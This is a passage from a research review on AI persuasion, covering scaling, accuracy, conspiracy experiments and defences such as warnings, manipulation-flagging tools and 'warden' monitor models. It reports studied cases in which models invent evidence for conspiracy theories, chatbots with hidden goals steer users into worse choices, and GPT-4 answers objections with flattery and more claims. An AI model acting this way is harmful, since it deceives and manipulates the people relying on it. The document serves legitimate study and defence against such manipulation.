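In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an open model of 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to favour the one that had changed people's ratings more. When 835 Americans read the resulting texts, the training on arguments had raised the persuasive effect by 0.30 SD,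 while the training on pairs had added only 0.03 SD.

This is roughly the opposite of the 2025 result, in which imitation did almost nothing and ranking replies helped. The starting point may explain part of the difference, since a model just trained on conspiracy websites has more to gain from good examples. The study was also small, with about 167 people in each condition and a margin of error of around 0.2 SD, so it could have missed a useful effect from the last stage. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, which conflicts with much larger studies.

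None of these experiments let a model learn by trial and error from live conversations with thousands of people. A company with a popular chatbot could do that, and the existing curves don't show how persuasive the resulting model would be.

### Information and personal data

Changing the prompt is an easier way to make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, each model received one of eight instructions at random. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the person's moral values or asking at length about their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

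The instruction to use facts worked best when information density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, was high. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent across the companies' models. Larger models and better post-training therefore seem to increase persuasion partly by increasing the number of claims.

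But more claims can't be the whole explanation. With the reward model, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The reward model probably also picked replies that were better in other ways, such as making a point that suited the conversation.

Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion as the number of claims grows. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than slowed AI. At 0.3 pp per claim, that would have made it 7.5 pp more persuasive, but the actual difference was 4.2 pp. The persuasive effect followed the logarithm of the number of claims, so doubling the claims from 20 to 40 would add only as much as doubling them from 10 to 20.

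The same prompt can make one newer model more persuasive and another less so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how much conversations with each model changed the share of people who supported a policy. An information prompt increased this effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reduced it from 20.4 to 11.0 points for GPT-5. Without the prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions tended to produce larger changes in support.

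Personal data increased persuasion much less than many people feared. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial views and reasons for them, and also trained models and reward models on details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

Clumsy personalisation can make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' recommendation. It was less persuasive than a plain version when it either drew analogies from the person's job or hobbies or added praise and emojis. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, so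 a subtler one might do better.

Memory could make personalisation more powerful, because a system could learn over months what persuades someone. *MERIT* (2026) describes such a memory, which records past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and what each side conceded. But the system is built around personas, so it doesn't show how much real people would change their views.

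The best evidence on how a chatbot's memory affects people comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept talking to it, and less because of whether it remembered them. Repeated contact might therefore increase persuasion even without memory, but the trial wasn't about persuasion and didn't test this.

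Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personal data could achieve. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect, then measured the actual effect. It was 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among people who had initially disagreed. In these conversations, the AI made 22 claims on average, about four times the overall average, and a larger share of them were inaccurate. The estimate is for the best mixture of methods the researchers tried, so methods they didn't try could exceed it.

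### Newer models and voice

General AI ability rose quickly after those experiments, so newer models provide a natural test of whether persuasion jumps too. Chen and colleagues tested seven models in two rounds with 19,145 people. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the researchers conclude that general progress has made models substantially more persuasive.

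Their second round, in November, tested newer models from three of the four companies. The chatbots in this round argued only against people's existing views, so the raw results aren't comparable with August's, but Grok 4 took part in both rounds and can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's model was 3 pp ahead of Grok 4 in August, and its successor was 6 pp ahead in November. OpenAI's went from 1 pp behind to 4 pp ahead, and Google's from 1 to 3 pp ahead. These differences suggest that the newer models are somewhat more persuasive, but each change has a margin of error of about 5 pp, and none looks like crossing a threshold.

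The comparison with experts, which ran until May 2026, used a mix of older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones, such as GPT-5.4. AI's average effect in the first two of its experiments was 13.9 pp, between the 11.8 pp of the best unmodified model in the 2025 experiments and the 15.9 pp estimated for the best combination. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different issues and control groups and the later one included older models, but it shows no sign of a jump in persuasive effect.

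Voice doesn't clearly make AI more persuasive either. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. GPT-4o had a position to defend but wasn't instructed to persuade. It moved people by 0.96 points on a 0–10 scale (9.6 pp) when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points (3.8 pp) when it argued that feminism had gone too far. The larger shift is similar to what GPT-4o achieved in text. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents, and on average a male voice was no more persuasive than a female one. Neither experiment included a text version for comparison, so voice could still be more persuasive than text.

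### Extending the line

The gains in the 2025 experiments are easier to compare as equivalent increases in compute, with each tenfold increase worth 1.59 pp.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent number of tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 pp | 0.3 |
| Reward model, companies' models | 0.63 pp | 0.4 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 1.4 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 1.5 |
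| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp | 2.2 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 pp | 2.3 |

If the linear trend holds, size alone won't produce an irresistible persuader. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, going from 12 to 50 pp would take about 24 more tenfold increases. Even at 2.13 pp, the top of the interval, it would take about 18. Starting from the estimated 4 × 10²⁵ calculations used to train GPT-4o, 24 tenfold increases would bring the total to 4 × 10⁴⁹, or roughly one calculation for every three atoms in the Earth.

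Post-training could cover the 38 percentage points much sooner. The improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o was about as large as the gain from using 160 times as much compute, and eleven improvements of that size would be enough. OpenAI released the two versions seven months apart, so at that pace eleven improvements would take a little over six years. But one improvement isn't enough to establish a pace, and later gains may be harder to achieve.

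The rating scale would also distort the curve long before then. If people in the control group average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 50 pp requires everyone who talks to the AI to finish at 100. The curve has to flatten as it approaches that limit, even if the persuader keeps improving at the same rate. If ratings follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve that rises 1.59 pp per tenfold increase at its midpoint, raising the average from 50 to 95 would take about 46 tenfold increases, instead of the 28 that a straight line predicts. Flattening near the top therefore wouldn't show that the remaining people were better at resisting.

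At the bottom of the scale, the distortion can make the trend appear to bend upward. On the same S-shaped curve, someone who starts at 10 moves about 0.6 points with the first tenfold increase, but about 1.6 points per tenfold increase once they reach the middle. A researcher who studied only firm opponents might conclude that AI had suddenly become better at persuading them. Real ratings don't follow this curve exactly, since opponents in the 2025 experiments moved further than the average person. Both scaling studies used issues chosen to limit these problems, though the second did so only in its initial experiment.

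A new method could also depart from the straight-line trend, which describes only the methods that researchers have tried. This has already happened once on a small scale. The 2024 study predicted a ceiling for single messages, and there may be one, but switching to conversation increased persuasion as much as a large increase in compute. Reinforcement learning on live human reactions could have a bigger effect, which we couldn't predict from a graph of today's models.

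The line may not apply to actions, since both scaling studies measured only opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of petitions and donations, prompting the model to use information was no better than other prompts at getting people to act. A training method that improved persuasion by adding information could therefore change opinions more without making people more likely to sign or donate.

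## Whether AI persuasion depends on the quality of the reasons given

AI systems tend to persuade people more when they make more claims, but that doesn't show whether people weigh each claim or give in to the sheer number. Researchers can in principle distinguish the two with the reasons test, by checking whether worse reasons would have led to a different decision.

### Strong and weak arguments

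Psychologists have used a version of this test since around 1980. It belongs to the elaboration likelihood model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of when people think through ("elaborate" on) what they hear. People who are able and motivated to do this take the "central route", and their opinion depends on how good the arguments are. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

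Nobody can observe whether a person is persuaded by a message's arguments or by something else. Researchers therefore write two messages for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones, and randomly assign each person to one of them. If the strong message persuades people much more, they were weighing the arguments, but if both messages work equally well, something else persuaded them.

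In an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, students read either three or nine arguments for making undergraduates pass an extra exam. The arguments were either all strong or all weak. Students the exam wouldn't affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students it would affect, quality mattered much more, and extra weak arguments didn't increase their agreement. Adding good arguments can therefore persuade people whether or not they are thinking hard.

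A reason can be bad because it is false or because it is weak. Suppose a campaigner who wants to close a swimming pool falsely says that it lost £2 million last year. That would be a strong reason if it were true. If he says that the sign outside has faded, he's right, but this is hardly a reason to close a pool. A resident with good judgment could easily dismiss the faded sign and still believe the invented loss, because recognizing a weak argument doesn't require knowing whether the pool's accounts are accurate. The classic experiments vary how strong the arguments are, while research on AI has mostly measured whether the claims are true.

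### Accuracy in the political experiments

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81 percent of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

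Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | No clear change | +4.9 pp |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | No clear change | −2.5 pp |

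The prompt that asked for facts and evidence also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 percent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the other prompts. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

False claims don't seem to have made these models more persuasive. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of well-supported ones. The instruction to fabricate made only 2.5 percent more of the claims inaccurate, so that experiment couldn't show much about the effect of lying.

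In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also just as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. Targets rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in suspicion.

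So the targets probably couldn't tell true claims from false ones, at least in a 14-minute conversation in which the AI made about 37 claims. But they may still have considered the content. If the false claims supported the conclusion as well as the true ones did, a careful listener who believed them all would have given both the same weight.

### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether evidence can persuade people, since many psychologists have thought that people believe them in order to satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some participants then had a three-round conversation of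 about eight minutes in which GPT-4 Turbo responded to their evidence and argued against the theory. The control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

Belief fell by about 20 percent and had not recovered two months later. In the original paper, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other.

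*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset in September 2026. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasts two months. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have also used the method to reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. The main finding therefore looks sound, though the original paper's more detailed figures may have changed.

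A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from these conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants, 1.2 percent, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind control experiments. The AI didn't significantly reduce their belief, as one would expect if the outcome depended on the facts. But this group was very small, and GPT-4 Turbo may have argued less forcefully against something it had learned was true.

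*Just the facts*, which comes closest to testing the role of reasons directly, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when it was concise, when it told people that it aimed to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect when the researchers told it to persuade people without using counterevidence.

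This is good evidence that the content mattered. If people had just been giving in to a fluent and confident partner, the version without evidence should have worked too, and the concise version should have worked less well. But the experiment didn't compare good evidence with bad, so an invented study might have convinced people just as well as a real one.

### Talking people into conspiracy beliefs

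In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it before and after an AI argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

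| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, it was as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it refuted one, and they reported learning more new information.

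The instruction cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. In 14.8 percent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose 64 percent as much as it did with the standard version. Weaker arguments therefore explain a bit more than half of the two-thirds reduction, and the failures to promote the theory explain the rest.

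True claims probably worked less well because false ones can be invented to fit the argument. A model arguing that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft can invent a leaked document that would settle the matter, while a model limited to true claims has only suggestive coincidences. People seem to have noticed that the coincidences were weaker evidence, even though they couldn't have told that the document was fake. This would also explain why lying seemed to add little in the political experiments, since most policies have real facts on both sides and a persuader rarely needs to invent any.

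People can also mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. The instruction to be accurate may therefore have worked partly by making the model present facts more fairly, as well as by stopping it from inventing them. However, the comparison isn't randomised, so the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them.

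The fourth experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of their claims, 41, 82 and 89 percent were false, respectively, so the more persuasive models had lower shares of false claims. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it does not support the idea that more lies make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

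### Signs that people could still tell the difference

Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often than arguing against it, a difference the average changes don't show. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory, but only 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. False arguments led many people to think a theory might have some truth to it, but convinced fewer.

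In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, none of the models significantly increased that share, though most had greatly increased belief in the theory. People may have had doubts that their belief ratings didn't capture, or they may have thought harder once their reputation was involved, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when the exam would affect them.

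The researchers also told people when the AI had misled them, and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals to control people's behaviour. Their confidence that it was rose from 49 percent to 99 percent after GPT-4o invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

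Under the review test, a decision is under deliberative control only if people stand by it once they know how they were influenced. By that standard, most of these new beliefs were not under deliberative control. The correction suggests that people could still respond to reasons, since they changed their minds again when they got better ones, but they may instead have believed whoever spoke last. The second conversation was also an attempt at persuasion by AI, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds if the researchers had only told them about the lies.

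### Arguing back

People usually look for problems with an argument when they weigh it, but experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest that they do this less when they think they are talking to a machine. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases.

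People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many said an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

This is a real loss of scrutiny, because the arguments came from the same source and only the label differed. It can't easily explain AI's lead over human experts, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell targets whether their partner was an AI or a human. The effect may depend on the subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI. People may not bother to argue with a machine about when others exercise, because few care much about it, but someone who has spent years on a theory that the moon landings were faked probably would argue.

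Arguing back doesn't always help, either. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of all 4,339 prompts that 72 Boston Consulting Group employees wrote while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added more supporting statistics. If they kept pushing, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion, then appealed in more varied ways to its credibility, its logic and its relationship with them.

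The consultants were trying to do what the reasons test requires, but they were asking GPT-4 to check its own answers. When they raised a good objection, GPT-4 responded with more claims when it should have become less confident or changed its answer, so the most careful people may have faced the most persuasion. The study shows how checking could fail, but not how often it does or how far the consultants changed their minds. It describes only GPT-4's tactics, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

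### Missing information or missing deliberation

These results fit two explanations. People may be deliberating well enough but unable to check the facts, so whoever supplies the facts can lead them to a false conclusion. Or there may be so many claims that people stop deliberating and treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

The conspiracy experiments mostly favour the first reading. Removing the evidence eliminated the effect, but making the AI concise did not. Restricting the AI to true claims made it less persuasive when it argued for false theories. People who like to think also seem to be easier to persuade. *Just the facts* found larger effects among those who scored higher on open-minded thinking, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people with a higher "need for cognition", or enjoyment of thinking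 things through, were more susceptible. If AI worked by replacing thought, these people should have been harder to persuade.

Some details of the comparison with experts support the same conclusion. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone didn't explain the persuasion. AI's advantage over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, against 7.0 pp), perhaps because they could recognise some of the false claims or had already heard the true ones.

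The best evidence for the second reading is the effect of AI's speed. Hackenburg and colleagues think that long, rapid messages may have left people less time to find objections, and slowing the AI down reduced its effect. The second reading also offers a simple explanation for why accuracy made so little difference. But someone who weighs every claim and can't check any of them would be misled just as easily, so the finding about accuracy is only weak evidence against the first reading.

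Trust in AI is equally ambiguous. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. They might have let trust replace their judgement, or they might have reasoned that a source they consider reliable deserves more weight, as people do when they read an encyclopedia.

How long the effects last is a better clue. If people had thought less about the AI's arguments than about the human persuaders', the AI's effect on political views should have faded faster. It didn't, but this doesn't show that either group was thinking hard. Most of the political effect disappeared within months, while the fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted for at least two months. People may have thought more carefully about the conspiracy theories. Another possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of political issues, while few will come across a new argument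 that the moon landings were fake.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people deliberate about conspiracy theories without being able to check the facts, but much weaker evidence that they do so about political opinions. Participants in the political experiments were paid to discuss an issue assigned at random or chosen by the researchers, and they faced no consequences for getting it wrong. In that respect they were like the students whom the exam wouldn't affect, who agreed more when they read more arguments, even bad ones.

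None of these experiments gave people a large number of deliberately weak arguments from an AI. If 37 weak claims persuaded people about as well as 37 strong ones, people would be responding to the number of claims instead of judging them. If the weak claims failed, people would have shown that they can still judge an argument, though a strong but false one could still easily mislead them.

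## Whether training, warnings and assistants still protect people

Researchers have tested training, warnings and AI assistants against persuasive chatbots, and the best of these protections cut the chatbots' success by half or more. If AI persuasion had reached the saturation threshold, protecting people would hardly change how often it succeeded, so current systems are still short of that threshold in these settings. But some protections may work by making people suspicious of everything, including good advice, and nobody has shown that they would work against a much stronger persuader.

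### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they build up resistance to disease through vaccination. In an inoculation, a person is warned that someone may attack their view, then practises refuting a weakened version of the attack. In the swimming pool example, a neighbour might warn the resident that a campaigner will visit and probably quote the winter attendance, then ask him what is wrong with that figure, so that he has an answer ready when the campaigner arrives.

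Komissarov (2026) writes in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that refuting weak attacks on a belief protects people better than collecting more reasons to hold it. The protection also extends to attacks the training didn't cover.

Much recent work uses inoculation against misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made people rate misinformation as 0.36 SD less credible but didn't clearly reduce their willingness to share it. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second video ads about manipulation techniques. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, at a cost of about five US cents per view. But spotting a technique in a test is easier than resisting it, and Wang, Phillips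 and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, doubt that the skill carries over to everyday scrolling.

The protection also fades, usually over several weeks. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a 15-minute game whose benefits wore off within two months, but lasted three months when researchers tested the players repeatedly. Forgetting seems to be part of the problem. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that boosters aimed at memory prolong the protection. The experiments with AI persuaders below measured protection only within a single session, so that protection may fade too.

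### Playing the part of a language model

LLMimic, the training exercise mentioned earlier with an odds ratio of 0.58, has participants play a language model in training for about 15 minutes. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose whichever of two acceptable answers a reward model would prefer. Some of the examples involve persuasion, such as writing messages that encourage people to lose weight. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 Americans either did the exercise or watched a video about the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without any specific cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain ones. No real money changed hands, but the researchers told participants to act as if it would.

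The training reduced the odds that people gave in by 42 percent, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.34 to 0.99) is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 66 percent to 1 percent. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one of every 22 experiments (*p* = .045).

It's unclear whether the training improved people's judgement or just made them harder to persuade. The chatbots' success rates fell in every scenario, including the charity appeal, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible limitation. They also see signs of better judgement. Among people who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But the training also affected who paid, so these groups aren't comparable. Trained participants also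 rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which is a doubtful sign of better judgement because the chatbot was promoting certain hotels.

We also don't know how the training worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores didn't predict who gave in. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a text comes from an AI does little to protect them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people policy messages that moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95 percent of those who saw a label about the author believed it, but the labels did not significantly change the effect. Earlier studies were more mixed. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people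 in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Those judgments may differ from whether the arguments changed their minds.

Revealing a chatbot's purpose protects people much better than labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to take and to hide its goal.

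The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they seem to have thought about what the chatbot wrote instead of ignoring it.

A general warning can reduce AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a paragraph explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Warnings cut the change in political views by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 59). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The true reduction may be larger, because the AI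 usually argued against people's initial views, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion.

If inoculation works by giving people practice in refuting arguments, these results are surprising, because the warnings included no practice. Perhaps many people don't expect a chatbot to have an agenda, so learning that it might have one changes how they read everything it writes. If so, warnings will have less effect as more people become wary of chatbots without being warned.

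### Interfaces that point out manipulation

Some researchers have built interfaces that warn people during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful objective. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see tags on its manipulative messages. They could open a tag to read which tactic the message used and what its purpose might be.

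Belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without the tags and by 3.3 points with them. Some of the 3.3-point rise may not be due to persuasion, because the researchers offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again.

The chatbot planned its tactics before each reply, and DISARM used that plan to write the tags. An interface outside the laboratory would not have the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human judges, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings can help, but not how to produce them without the chatbot's plan.

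In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered their choices. The study used a classifier that read only the conversation. It agreed with the experiment's script on about 80 percent of the chatbot's messages, and most of its errors were false alarms. Participants without protection followed the steering 71.7 percent of the time. Those who saw warnings at the suspicious message, which they could dismiss, followed it 53.7 percent of the time. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of the group with these warnings.

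More demanding protection didn't work better. People followed the steering 63.0 percent of the time when they had to write a reply to each warning, 60.0 percent when they had the tactics explained beforehand, and 59.3 percent when they also wrote a manipulative message of their own. None of these groups differed significantly from the unprotected one, though 30 people per group could be too few to detect a real benefit.

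### A private adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a "warden", a second language model that reads the user's conversation with the first and sends the user a private note when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block the first model's messages, and the user can ignore its advice.

In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI: which candidate to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, where to invest, and which business plan to present. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. People made the choice that served that goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions. In hiring it was 19 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

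The warden also raised false alarms about honest assistants, and people working with an honest assistant made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. Some of these mistakes did little harm. When the warden warned against sharing a folder, people usually offered the coding assistant individual files instead. In the investment task, however, the warden flagged honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation, which encouraged some people to be too cautious.

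The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored. Wachowiak and colleagues varied its strength in simulations that used language models in place of human users. Steering succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The result for the weak warden is encouraging because people may not have access to a model as strong as the one trying to persuade them. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations probably exaggerate the benefit.

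### Comparing the protections

Odds ratios put these results on a common scale. Without a warden, the odds that steering succeeded were 65.4 ÷ 34.6 = 1.89. With one, they were 30.4 ÷ 69.6 = 0.44, which gives an odds ratio of 0.23. For results on a rating scale, a reduction of *d* standard deviations corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly e^(−1.81*d*), so DISARM's reduction of 0.50 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.40.

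| Protection | Success or shift without it | Success or shift with it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | 65.4% | 30.4% | 0.23 |
| DISARM's tags | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 0.40 |
| AI Watchdog's dismissable warnings | 71.7% | 53.7% | 0.46 |
| LLMimic training | – | – | 0.58 |
| Showing the chatbot's instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 0.64 |
| "AI-generated" label | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | About 1 |

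The table doesn't rank the protections fairly, because some persuaders had more influence to remove than others. Showing people the chatbot's instructions removed half of its effect, but removing the full 12.6 points would still have given an odds ratio of only about 0.43, because people's opinions on the policies already varied so widely. Orchinik and Rand's 48 percent is also a share of the persuasive effect, so it can't be converted into an odds ratio on its own. The warden's figure, in contrast, can overstate the protection, because some people would have picked the worse option without any AI, and a warden can correct those mistakes too.

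For a protection as strong as the warden, saturation, as defined earlier, would begin at a success rate of about 99.7 percent, far above any rate in the table.

### Discernment or suspicion

A protection improves discernment if it helps people tell good reasons from bad ones. Suppose a woman believes 80 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones. A course that improved her discernment might leave her believing 80 true headlines and 20 false ones, while a course that only made her more suspicious might leave her believing 60 and 20. A researcher who tested her only on false headlines would consider the courses equally good. Comparing odds ratios for true and false headlines distinguishes them, because the suspicion course multiplies her odds of believing a headline by 0.375 in both cases, while the discernment course does so only for false headlines.

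Psychologists have disagreed about whether inoculation helps people tell misinformation from real information or just makes them more suspicious of both. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two studies that concluded it mainly made people more sceptical of all news. Supporters of inoculation responded with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did help people tell the two apart. The meta-analysis of 42 studies also found that inoculated people rated real information as more credible, by 0.20 SD, whereas general suspicion would lower those ratings.

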